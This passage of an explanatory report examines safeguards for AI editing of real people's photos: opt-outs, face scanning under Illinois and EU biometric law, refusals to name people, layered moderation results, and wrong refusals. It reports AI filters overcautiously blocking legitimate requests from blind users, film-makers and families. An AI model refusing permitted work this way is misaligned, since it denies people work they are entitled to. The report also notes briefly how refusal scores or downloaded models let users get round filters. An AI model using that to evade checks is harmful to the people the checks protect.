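An opt-out also handles satire badly, because it lets targets block satire of themselves, and the ministers who most warrant it may be the most likely to opt out. OpenAI's joint statement with the King estate acknowledged free speech interests but gave public figures or their families the final say over the use of their likeness (Fortune, 2025). Fortune noted that it was unclear whom OpenAI would consider a public or historical figure.

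These arguments are easier to reconcile if the rule depends on how the picture is used. A person's public role doesn't turn sexual images of them or fake endorsements by them into political comment, so bans on both can apply equally to the minister and the colleague. A looser rule can then apply to caricature and commentary on public conduct, for which only the minister is a reasonable subject.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits fake endorsements, deceptive synthetic media and campaign messages at scale, including visual ones. Since October 2026, the company has also responded to requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). For example, a user who asks for a picture of officials dumping ballots in a river gets an illustration that few people would mistake for evidence.

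The cartoon rule depends on the event in the picture, so the service can apply it without recognising anybody. This avoids false matches and protects an unknown poll worker as well as a candidate. But it also restricts users with a good reason to want realism, such as a filmmaker recreating a historical case of fraud. The rule covers only one kind of deception, so the other rules would have to deal with a realistic picture of a candidate taking a bribe.

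### The burden of opting out

When OpenAI introduced its opt-out in 2025, Willison wondered whether public figures would rush to use it. OpenAI hasn't published the number of requests. A low number wouldn't prove that people were content, since many may not have known about the form.

Opting out is manageable for a film star, whose agency can send the request to every company with an image model. Someone who became briefly famous against their will has no agent to do this, so they must find each company's form and presumably prove who they are, and they may have to repeat the process when a new service appears. Opting in shifts that work to the people who want to use the likeness, but it rules out unauthorised satire and still requires the service to recognise everyone who hasn't opted in.

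In July 2026, Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let users create pictures of other people by tagging their Instagram accounts. TechSpot's *Meta's new AI tool can generate images of you* (2026) reports that all public profiles were included unless their owners opted out. A profile counted as public if strangers could see it, so if the colleague had never made her account private, the tool treated her the same way as a pop star.

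The talent agency CAA publicly called on Meta to protect people's likenesses better (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Within days, Meta deactivated the feature (Moon, 2026, *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images*). Private users, who previously had to find the opt-out setting on their own, benefited too.

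## Face scanning and the privacy of the people scanned

Suppose an image service lets private people opt out, and the colleague in the beach photo does so. To recognise her in other people's uploads, the service has to store a template of her face, even though she opted out because she wanted to be left alone. It also has to compute a template of every other face that users upload and compare it with hers. Unlike her, those other people didn't agree to have their faces scanned, and most of them will never know about it.

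A service with no opt-out list has a milder version of the same problem, because it still analyses pictures of people who often aren't its users and haven't consented. How much this intrudes on their privacy depends mainly on what the software computes and what the company keeps.

### What each design collects and keeps

| Design | What the software computes | What the company needs to keep | Can it find the same person again? |
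|---|---|---|---|
| Person label | "Person" or "no person" | At most the label | No |
| Age estimate | An age or age group | At most the estimate | No |
| Temporary template | A list of numbers for each uploaded face | The result of the comparison | Only if the person is on the list it searches |
| Permanent list | A template for each listed person | The templates, for as long as it uses the list | Yes, in any later upload |

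Services usually combine the last two designs, but each affects different people. If 1,000 people have opted out and users upload portraits of a million others, the service can have consent from the 1,000 and still scan the million without asking them.

The table leaves out the photo itself. Deleting a template achieves much less if the company keeps the uploaded photo, because it can compute the template again later.

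Data protection law has a principle called data minimisation, which means collecting only the data a purpose requires and keeping it no longer than necessary. Computing a template just to decide whether the stricter rules apply to the navy suit edit would go against this principle.

### Illinois's biometric privacy law

The most important American law here is the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA. It protects "biometric identifiers", which it limits to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The term excludes photographs, demographic data, and descriptions of tattoos, height or hair colour. The Act also covers information based on an identifier and used to identify someone.

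Before a company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a written release, which can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It can't sell the data, even with the person's consent.

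People can sue companies directly and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. If an image service negligently scanned 50,000 Illinois residents without permission, in ten uploads each, it could owe $500 million at $1,000 a scan. A 2024 amendment allows only one recovery per person for repeated collection by the same method, which cuts the total to $50 million. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Illinois, has since applied this limit to cases already pending in 2024, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

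AI companies have already faced such claims. Knowing Machines' *When I use GenAI products like ChatGPT, can they collect my data?* mentions suits by users against OpenAI and against Prisma Labs, which makes the portrait app Lensa.

### A face scan that identifies nobody

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him, so he was in much the same position as the colleague. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature looked for a user's friends in new photos. It followed the usual steps of face recognition, and Facebook called the numbers computed from a new photo a "face signature". The software compared this signature only with stored templates of Facebook users who had turned on face recognition and were connected to the uploader. It then deleted the signature, whether or not it found a match.

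Zellmer sued under BIPA. The trial court ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta, on this part of the case, reasoning that a company couldn't get consent from every stranger in a photo. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reasoning in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Judge Nelson, 2024). BIPA protects the data of "a person" as well as "a customer", so it covers people who have never dealt with the company. On this reading, an image service can't defend itself by saying it had no way to ask the colleague.

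Meta still won, because the judges held that an "identifier" has to be capable of identifying someone, even if it is a scan of face geometry. A Meta product manager had stated that nobody could reverse-engineer a face signature and that non-users remained anonymous to Facebook. Zellmer countered that a signature could predict a person's age and gender and included the position of the face in the photo. The judges weren't persuaded, because gender rules out only about half the population and adding age still doesn't single anyone out. The software had also wrongly matched Zellmer to a woman.

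This reasoning strongly favours person labels and age estimates, neither of which can tell a company who someone is, but it is much less reassuring about templates. A face signature was useful for tagging because it could match a stored template of the same person. Zellmer's matched nothing because Facebook had no template of him. If the same software searched a celebrity list, it would identify the film stars on it, and it would identify the colleague once she had opted out.

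The judges also did not decide whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. A company therefore can't be sure that quick deletion keeps it outside the Act.

### Who has to be able to identify her?

Ferrero (2025) argues in *Identifiable to Whom?*, a law review comment, that courts have since read the decision more narrowly than its wording requires. Some courts have dismissed claims because the company that collected the data couldn't itself identify the person. Ferrero would apply BIPA if anyone could use the data to identify them.

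The difference matters most for people who don't use the service. Suppose an image service keeps a template of the colleague's face but can't identify her. It then passes the template to a data broker, which can identify her because it has her staff portrait and compatible software. Under the narrow reading, she might have no claim against the service because she never gave it her name or email address.

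Ferrero's proposal seems better suited to a law about data that people can't change after a leak. It would not restrict simple detection, because nobody can identify a person from the label "photorealistic adult".

The Illinois Supreme Court could adopt a different test from the Ninth Circuit's. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* that the Ninth Circuit isn't ordinarily the leading authority on an Illinois statute.

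A company's own documents can also undermine its defence. Biometric Update reports that plaintiffs suing Arlo, which makes home security cameras, cited the company's patents as evidence that its scans could identify particular people. The court allowed the case to proceed to discovery, when each side must disclose evidence. If an image service tells a court that its face scans can't identify anyone, the plaintiffs will probably check its patents too.

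### Matching a picture instead of a face

A service can look for copies of a known picture without analysing the face in it. The software computes a hash, a short digital signature of the picture, and compares it with stored hashes.

In *Martell v. X Corp*, Mark Martell argued that X violated Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) by hashing a photo of himself that he had uploaded. He said X checked the photo for nudity and similar content with Microsoft's PhotoDNA software, and that hashing a picture with a face in it necessarily meant scanning the face. Judge Sunil Harjani of the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the complaint in June 2024 because Martell hadn't alleged any facts to support this. A hash can simply be a record of the whole photo. Harjani added that the answer could be different if the software scanned people's faces and saved those scans in the hash.

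Harjani also raised a practical problem with applying BIPA to scans that identify nobody, because the company wouldn't know whom to notify or ask for consent. This is a good argument for not applying the law to person labels. Applied to templates, though, it could let a company avoid the duty to ask people by making sure it doesn't know who they are, which is the outcome Ferrero wants to prevent.

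In *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?*, Goldman (2024) thought Martell's argument made no sense technologically. If it had succeeded, platforms might have needed written permission from everyone in a picture before checking it for child sexual abuse material.

A hash would be a fairly private way for the colleague to block one beach photo. She could report the photo, and the service could store its hash without storing anything about her face. But this wouldn't block any other photo from the same afternoon.

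### Keeping the template on the user's phone

A company can also avoid holding face templates by leaving them on the user's device. Samsung's Gallery app scans the photos on a phone, makes a template of each face and groups pictures of the same person. Samsung users sued, complaining that they couldn't turn this off and that Samsung had never asked for their consent.

In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit ruled for Samsung in *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, holding that a company possesses or collects biometric data only if it has some control over the data. The plaintiffs had alleged that Samsung controlled the software, but not that it could access, change or use the templates. They suggested that the templates might reach Samsung's cloud through users' photo backups, but gave no plausible support for this.

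The judges gave the example of a camera lucida, an old drawing aid that projects a subject onto paper. An artist could use one to record a sitter's features accurately, but the company that made it wouldn't control the portraits.

The appeals court assumed that Samsung's templates were covered and decided the case on the question of control, so its ruling doesn't settle whether the templates are biometric identifiers. The trial judge had decided in 2024 that the software recognised faces without identifying individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024).

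Most image services can't use this defence because users send their pictures to the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026) warns that companies will probably need a different argument if they transmit biometric data or retain access to them. It also notes that the decision binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit.

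Another case involves a product closer to an image editor, a Gunnar Optiks tool that let shoppers see how its glasses would look on their faces. A customer alleges that the tool scanned faces and transmitted the data. The Seventh Circuit revived the suit in July, according to *Seventh Circuit Revives Illinois Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Gunnar Optiks* (2026), by the customer's lawyers at DiCello Levitt. The appeal concerned an exemption for health care, so the court hasn't decided whether Gunnar broke the law. Still, the case shows that a company can be sued over face scanning even when its purpose is harmless.

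Companies that process faces on the device are still drawn into expensive litigation. In late July 2026, shortly before the Samsung decision, a federal judge let a suit over Apple's Photos app proceed as a class action. *Illinois Photos.app People Album Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that puts the amount at stake at $32.5 billion, which would be 6.5 million people at $5,000 each. Apple can now cite the Samsung ruling, but the plaintiffs may have better evidence of control.

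### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also bases its rules on biometric data on identification. It defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Companies may not process such data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A photo of an identifiable person is personal data even if the service never computes a face template, so the service needs a legal basis for using it.

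The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, without requiring that the data allow unique identification. It distinguishes identification, such as searching an upload for public figures, from verification, such as ByteDance's check of a new photo against a verified face. It also defines biometric categorisation, which assigns people to groups, such as age groups, based on their biometric data.

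An age check could therefore be biometric categorisation even though it doesn't identify anyone. The definition excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. The Act's introductory text gives photo filters on social networks as a possible example. An image service could argue that its age check is similar, but the check exists for safety, and the image editor would work without it.

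The Act also bans some practices, which OpenAI lists in its guidance for customers. They include building face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage, and categorising people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. Age isn't among the listed traits. A service building a celebrity list would be safer choosing reference photos of particular people than collecting every face it can find online.

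The table applies these laws to the four designs. The entries for templates are the least certain.

| Design | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Person label | Outside BIPA if the scan can't identify anyone | Ordinary rules for personal data |
| Age estimate | Same as for a person label | Ordinary rules, and possibly categorisation under the AI Act |
| Temporary template | Unsettled, with more risk if the person is on the list | Probably biometric data if the service uses it to search for a person |
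| Permanent list | Written release from each listed person | Explicit consent or another exception, and identification under the AI Act |

Consent is easiest to get for the permanent list, which holds the most sensitive data, because people can sign a form when they opt out. The people whose faces the service compares with the list have no similar opportunity to consent.

### Should a chatbot say who is in a photo?

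Someone might photograph a stranger on a train and ask a chatbot who she is. A multimodal model could identify her if it learned her face in training, so developers have had to decide whether to allow this.

OpenAI initially held back face analysis in 2023, partly because some places require consent to use biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. When it released image input that September, it had trained the model to refuse requests to name people or judge whether two photos showed the same person. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports tests with photos of celebrities, members of Congress, and employees, who served as examples of less public people. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reduced the model's accuracy at naming people to 0%.

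It also refused most questions about traits such as age and race. This caution caused problems for blind people. Be My Eyes, whose app helps them understand their surroundings, was testing a version that used OpenAI's model to describe photos. By September 2023, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. The system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions, which made it harder for people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos.

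Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) asked for descriptions of faces, and explicitly not for names. It argued that blind people should get the information a sighted person gets by looking around. OpenAI largely agreed and said it was designing safeguards that would let the app describe faces without identifying anyone.

Sighted people can also recognise their friends by looking, so a description without a name still leaves blind people at some disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledged this and hoped to find a way to let blind people identify others too. One possibility would be an album on the user's own phone, with photos of friends who have agreed to be in it. The app could then name those friends but would be unable to name strangers.

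OpenAI also left open whether models should name public figures, giving Alan Turing as an example. By mid-2025, developers differed on this. When the blogger minimaxir (2025) showed several models a photo of Barack Obama, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't name him, while models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba did. Gemini 2.5 Flash also correctly named all four actors on a film poster released after its training data ended, although the cast was already public, which may have helped.

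None of the models identified minimaxir from a profile photo that had been online since 2018, which suggests that the colleague was fairly safe from being identified by them, whatever their policies. But those models are now well over a year old, and minimaxir worried that later ones might start to recognise private people.

Misidentification is a separate danger. Mistral's model identified Priscilla Chan, who was walking beside her husband, Mark Zuckerberg, as Sheryl Sandberg, his former colleague at Meta, probably because Sandberg is associated with him. A wrong name could do real harm if the photo showed a suspected thief.

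OpenAI's current usage policies forbid real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and attempts to compromise other people's privacy, but they have no explicit rule about naming one person in one photo. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* lists ten limitations, such as miscounting objects, but doesn't mention naming people. Anthropic's documentation is clearer because it rules out using Claude to name people in images and says that Claude will refuse.

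When a chat model refuses to name someone in a picture, it limits what the user learns, but the company's software could still identify the person. For example, a safety monitor could recognise a president in an upload and apply a rule about political deepfakes, even though the chat model won't name him. The refusal is probably more valuable for a private person, because a stranger who knows her name can find her home or workplace.

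### What the safeguards give up

For private people, the best default is to detect that a picture shows a person without identifying who it is. A service can then block an edit that would put a woman in lingerie, because the picture shows a person and the request is sexual. But without identifying her, the service can't honour her opt-out, apply a special rule to public figures, or detect that five accounts are uploading different photos of the same woman.

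If a service does compute templates, deleting them after the check limits the damage from a data breach and makes them harder to reuse for another purpose. It doesn't remove the need for consent where BIPA applies, because the company must get the written release before it collects anything. Deletion also means that if a user complains that the service mistook her for a film star, staff can't examine the template that caused the match. The service could instead keep the similarity score and the decision for a few weeks, which would show how close the match was without storing her template.

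Checking faces on the phone offers less privacy than it seems to if the edit happens on a server, because the company receives the photo anyway. It is also less secure than checking on the server, because a user who controls the phone can alter the app so that it always reports "no person", and a celebrity list stored on millions of phones would be hard to keep secret. The company would have to repeat the check on its server to be sure of the result. An editor that runs entirely on the phone avoids sending the photo, but then the company can't run a second check to catch tampering.

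Everyone on a list limited to volunteers has at least agreed to have their face data stored. But the list doesn't protect the colleague if she has never heard of the service, and the service still has to scan everyone else to find the volunteers.

A volunteer list could search fewer faces by copying Facebook's tagging system, which compared a new face only with the templates of people connected to the uploader. With 300 connections and a false-match rate of 1 in a million, a stranger's face has about a 0.03% chance of a false match, compared with 63% for a list of a million people. Coworkers and former partners are often connected online, so this method could still catch many people who target someone they know. However, the company running it would need to know its users' connections. Meta already does, but a standalone image editor would have to start collecting its users' contacts, which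 creates another privacy problem.

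## The stricter rules and how the layers combine

If a service detects a person in the beach photo but doesn't identify her, it must decide which edits to allow based only on her presence and perhaps an estimate of her age. When companies detect a person, their responses have ranged from applying a slightly stricter filter to refusing the edit outright.

### What changes after the flag

The mildest change is a lower threshold. Suppose a filter scores finished pictures for nudity from 0 to 1 and normally blocks anything above 0.7. If the upload showed a real person, it blocks anything above 0.4. A beach scene that scores 0.5 passes if the model invented everyone in it but fails if it is an edit of the colleague's photo. OpenAI did something like this with the first version of Sora, whose nudity classifiers had stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text prompts. After testing, OpenAI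 tightened moderation further for uploads that showed people.

A lower threshold also blocks more harmless edits. If the colleague is wearing a swimsuit, brightening the photo produces another picture of a woman in a swimsuit, which might also score 0.5.

A service can also apply extra filters only when a real person appears, as OpenAI did with Sora 2, or restrict particular edits. OpenAI said that Sora's "characters" feature had an optional stricter mode that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Restricting edits can also cause offence. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang recalls that OpenAI's model used to refuse requests to make someone heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied something was wrong with being heavier or looking more Asian.

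The strictest response is to refuse every edit. ChatGPT's image tool did this for uploaded photos of children when OpenAI launched it in March 2025, and Sora 2 initially blocked all videos of real people except those who had created a cameo. By March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed the Sora rule and let users animate photos of friends and family if they stated that those people had consented. Photos of children and young-looking people got tighter limits. Every video made from a photo of a person carried a watermark when the user shared it, which made the video harder to pass off as real without limiting what users could make.

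### One photo, three requests

Suppose the user asks for three edits of the beach photo: brighten it, make the colleague look 30 years older, and undress her. The photo shows a real person, so a rule that depends only on the photo must either block all three edits, including the brightening, or allow all three, including the undressing.

The second request is the hardest to judge because the user may want the older face for a retirement card or to mock the woman pictured. If the photo showed a missing child instead, relatives might urgently need an aged version, but the ban in place when the image tool launched would have blocked it.

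A filter that checks only the wording can pass the first two requests and block the third, but it can fail when the same words come with a different photo. It could block a harmless request to "take the clothes off" when the photo shows a washing line, or pass a harmful request to "brighten this" when the photo is a dark nude that someone took in secret.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows how easily a test can hide this weakness. One existing test set pairs the same photographs with harmless and harmful prompts. A simple classifier that saw a blank grey canvas instead of each photograph still ranked a harmful case above a harmless one at least 96% of the time, because the wording alone revealed the answer. The three requests above would be a poor test for the same reason. The paper instead combines two scenes with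 two requests so that only one of the four combinations is unsafe, and identifying it requires both the picture and the wording.

A model that reads both the request and the image can still fail to connect them. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) uses pairs of inputs that differ in one word of the request or one small part of the image. In 78 cases, a model judged an unsafe image to be safe, but in 61 of them it correctly answered a question about what the image showed. So even with a better age estimator, a monitor could correctly detect a child in a photo and still approve an edit that is acceptable only for photos of adults.

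### How image editors treated the same requests

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much commercial image editors respond to the picture and how much to the wording of the instruction. They paired the same nine instructions with each of 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, from 11 categories such as violence, hate and sexual content. Three instructions were neutral, such as a request to improve the quality. Three were requests to hide sensitive details, and three were requests to make the picture more harmful.

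| Share blocked | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| Neutral instructions, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Harmless edits | 14.0% | 11.5% |

When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini allowed 13.1% of these edits on safe images and 12.7% on unsafe ones, while GPT allowed 18.5% and 18.3%. GPT's filter may also have depended on particular words. It refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although OpenAI's moderation software gave both texts the same score.

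The researchers acknowledge that the right response to the second row is debatable. Brightening a violent news photo creates no new violence, but brightening a secretly taken nude makes the abuse worse. Sexual pictures were the main exception to the general pattern. Across all nine instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe images in the sexual category and only 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to mature nudity filters, which companies have used for over a decade.

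The third row includes requests that would have reduced harm. Both editors blocked about a fifth of the attempts to blur or tone down an unsafe image, so someone who wants to hide a victim's face before sharing a photo as evidence could be refused.

The models blocked harmless edits much less often when the photos were ordinary. On 200 everyday pictures from another collection, Gemini blocked 3.6% of these edits and GPT blocked 0.7%. The comparable rates for the safe images in the main test, calculated from the published results, were 10.9% and 7.0%. Many of those images had themes close to a forbidden category.

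These results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini, which are well behind current models, and the test wasn't specifically about real people. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen editor on their own computers, where it blocked nothing. The stricter rules for real people are mostly part of the service around a model, so someone who runs a downloaded model can avoid them.

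### A fixed switch or a model that reads the policy

Google offers developers a setting called personGeneration. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, it has three values: "allow_all" permits people of any age, "allow_adult" permits only adults, and "dont_allow" permits no people or faces. The default depends on the model. A separate setting controls how readily the harmful-content filters block a picture.

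With "dont_allow", all three edits of the beach photo should fail. With "allow_adult", the switch permits all three, and the filter for sexual content has to stop the third. The switch doesn't interpret the request, so a clever prompt can't get around it. Developers also know in advance what it will do, although they can't always choose the value. In the EU, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, Veo 3 and 3.1 accept only "allow_adult". A reply in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation* quoted Google's regional limits after matstops asked why a paying customer was being "treated like a child".

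A switch also applies even when there is a good reason for an exception. The post *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard* describes a user's attempt to animate family scenes that Google's own Gemini had drawn. The user removed every mention of children from the prompt, then cut it down to the camera movement and the surroundings. Veo still blocked the request because the blocked content was in the picture. Without the picture, Veo accepted the prompt but generated a different character for every shot.

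Switches can produce odd results for adults too. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a user got a picture of a dog walking in a sunny park, but the request failed when the user added an adult man in a jogging suit. At the time, Google let only approved customers generate people.

The alternative is a model that processes the picture, the request and the written policy together. OpenAI had filters of this kind in the first Sora, though it described them as specialised for certain topics, including deceptive content. They received the upload, the prompt and the output, so they could detect combinations that broke the rules. Making a video took several seconds, which left time for a slow check. For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a monitor trained to reason about the intent of a prompt and the content policies.

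*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents a model that checks an image against whatever policy it is given. In principle, a company can change such a model's behaviour by rewriting the policy. If it replaced "no edits of photographed children" with "only cropping and colour correction", the mother from the earlier example could crop a stranger out of a photo with her son. A fixed classifier would need new labels or new software around it for the same change.

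Models don't always follow the new policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policy prompts each to test whether a model changes its verdict when the rules change. Existing models, including ones built for moderation, were unreliable at this. The paper's own model did best, with an average score of 76.9, but still made many mistakes. Both papers also test a simpler task than an image editor faces, because the models judge a picture against a policy without considering what the user wants done to it.

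A service can apply fixed rules to some edits and judgement to others. A fixed rule suits sexual edits of anyone who might be a child, because no explanation from the user should change the answer. Making an adult look 30 years older calls for judgement, and a mistake there usually does less damage.

### What two layers catch together

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 shows how much each of two layers of checks adds to the other. The prompt layer judges the request, and the image layer judges the finished picture. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules. An automated grader judged each image ten times and found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of those 685 each layer would have caught.

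| | Image layer caught it | Image layer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt layer caught it | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer missed it | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image layer caught 87.3% of the violating images and the prompt layer caught 77.2%. Together they caught 658, or 96.1%. Without the prompt layer, 60 more violating images would have reached the user.

If the layers made their mistakes independently, both would miss 12.7% × 22.8% of the images, or about 2.9%. That is about 20 images, instead of the 27 they actually missed. An image that got past one layer was therefore somewhat more likely than average to get past the other, though with a difference of only seven images, some of this could be chance.

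Both layers will probably miss some of the same cases because certain harms leave no evidence for either to detect. In its 2025 addendum, OpenAI noted that users could bully someone with a picture whose meaning only the target would understand. If the colleague's workmates have a cruel private joke about seagulls, a request to add a seagull to her photo and the resulting image would both look innocent.

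The same test on the "thinking" version of Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, seems at first to show weaker protection:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
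| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The filters caught a smaller share of harmful images in thinking mode, but the model also produced far fewer of them. OpenAI trained this version to turn a harmful request into a safe picture where it can. The remaining violations were probably subtler and harder for filters to detect. The last row, calculated from OpenAI's counts, shows that the two modes were almost equally safe overall. A filter's catch rate can therefore be misleading without the number of harmful images the model produces.

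These figures cover every policy area, including violence and self-harm, so the rates for pictures of real people could be higher or lower. OpenAI also doesn't report how many of the prompts included an uploaded photo. The model has since had two successors, and the card for Images 2.5 reports final outcomes without separating the layers.

Either layer can block a picture, so adding a layer also increases wrong refusals. If two layers each wrongly block 3% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly block 5.9%. A service could reduce this by blocking only when both layers flag a problem. In OpenAI's standard-mode test, though, that rule would have blocked 469 of the 685 violating images, or 68%.

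### Sora 2's results for sexual content

OpenAI tested Sora 2's production filters on videos made with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It reported separate results for sexual videos with and without someone's likeness.

| | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos passed |
|---|---|---|
| With a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Without a likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |

The filters missed 1.6% of the unsafe videos with a likeness, compared with almost 4% of those without one. They were also less likely to block harmless videos by mistake when the videos had a likeness. A lower threshold alone can't explain both results, because it would also have blocked more harmless videos.

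The extra classifiers for real people may have helped by giving the system better evidence. But the two groups contained different videos, and those with a likeness may have been easier to judge. OpenAI didn't publish the number of videos in each group, so it's hard to tell how meaningful the smaller gap is (1.4 percentage points for harmless videos).

The results suggest that stronger protection for real people doesn't have to mean more wrong refusals. But they don't cover uploads that the service rejected before making a video, and at launch Sora 2 rejected most photos of people at that stage.

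### The price of one more layer

OpenAI tested its 2025 image tool with and without one extra layer, the chat model's ability to refuse a request before it reached the tool. On the human testers' prompts, this layer cut the share of harmful results from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of permitted requests that were refused from 5.9% to 14.4%.

The balance varied a lot between tests. This table converts the changes in OpenAI's scores into cases per 1,000.

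| Test | Extra harmful results prevented | Extra permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers, all topics | 16 | 85 |
| Human testers, erotic content | 8 | 28 |
| Human testers, violent, abusive or hateful content | 38 | 122 |
| Automated attacks, all topics | 6 | 69 |
| Text prompts imitating everyday use | 3 | 3 |

In the first row, the layer refused about five permitted requests for each harmful result it prevented, if the test contained equal numbers of both kinds. Real traffic contains far more permitted requests, which would make the ratio worse, but most of them are much less likely to trigger a refusal than prompts written to probe the limits. The last row is the best guide to ordinary use, though it covers only text prompts, not uploaded photos.

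Even a small increase in the refusal rate can affect many requests. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If one request in 100 resembled those everyday test prompts, three extra refusals per 1,000 would come to about 120,000 a week.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which tested older image generators with text prompts, found the same trade-off across companies. Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). DALL·E 3 refused 88% of harmless prompts about individual privacy through ChatGPT, but only 7.5% through OpenAI's developer interface. The image model was the same, so most of the difference probably came from the layers around it.

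The extra layer seems easy to justify for requests to undress a real person, because the harm is severe and a wrongly refused user loses only a picture. For ageing or brightening, 85 extra refusals per 1,000 would be hard to defend. A service can apply the layer only to certain kinds of request, which is another reason to judge the request along with the photo.

### Who gets the wrong refusals

Wrong refusals affect some users more than others. Strict rules for children mostly affect families, teachers and people who film children, but they also affect adults who look young enough to be mistaken for children. Strict rules for nudity affect people who photograph swimming lessons or sell underwear. None of these users can avoid the problem by rewording their request, because the filter is reacting to the picture.

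The rule sometimes blocks the people it is meant to protect. In *Request allowlist access for Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a documentary company asks Google for permission to animate childhood photos of the women in its film, many of whom are now mothers and grandmothers. The film-makers planned only slight movements that would place each girl in the interview chair. An age check correctly finds a child in such a photo, even though the woman it shows is now an adult and can consent.

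Companies with an account manager can often get an exception, but individuals usually can't. In *Blocked from Paid Video Feature (Veo/Imagen) due to Allowlist Error 17301594*, a customer worked out from the support code that Veo had blocked a picture under its rules for children and that the project needed Google's approval. The customer's free support plan didn't allow technical support tickets, and Google's support chat couldn't change the setting, so the customer asked on a public forum for an engineer to help. Another user replied with the same code and problem.

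### What an explanation or an appeal can fix

That customer got a fairly good explanation but couldn't act on it. An explanation helps most when the user can change something. If the service reports that it detected a child in the background, the user can crop the photo. If it reports a sexual request when the user was asking for a washing line, rewording may be enough. Google Cloud's numerical codes let developers make such changes, but app users see only what the developer passes on, and Imagen's settings let developers turn the reasons off.

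Too much detail in a refusal would help people get around the rules. A user who learns that an edit scored 0.41 for nudity against a threshold of 0.40 can guess that a slightly longer skirt will pass. A service can mostly prevent this by telling users which rule the edit broke but not the score.

An appeal is more useful when the software has made a mistake that the user can't correct, such as taking a 25-year-old for a child. But it only helps if someone reviews it while the user still needs the picture. Google Cloud's sample error message for Veo includes an invitation to "send feedback", which may improve the filter later but isn't a promise of a new decision. OpenAI told Sora 2 users about enforcement actions and let them respond, which mattered for people who had lost access to their account. The Sora 2 system card doesn't describe a similar process for a single blocked video.

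Neither remedy helps the colleague much if the service wrongly allows an edit. Sora's "characters" feature came closest to helping, because people could see and delete every video that used their character, including other users' drafts. But she could have done this only for videos made with her own character. If someone uploaded her beach photo instead, she could report the result to OpenAI only after seeing it, and her workmates might have seen it by then.

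## Grok's edits of real people and the laws on such images

Grok has its own account on X, the social network that xAI owns. When the trouble began in December 2025, users could ask the account to alter someone's photo, and Grok would post the result publicly, where the person in the photo and everyone else could see it immediately.

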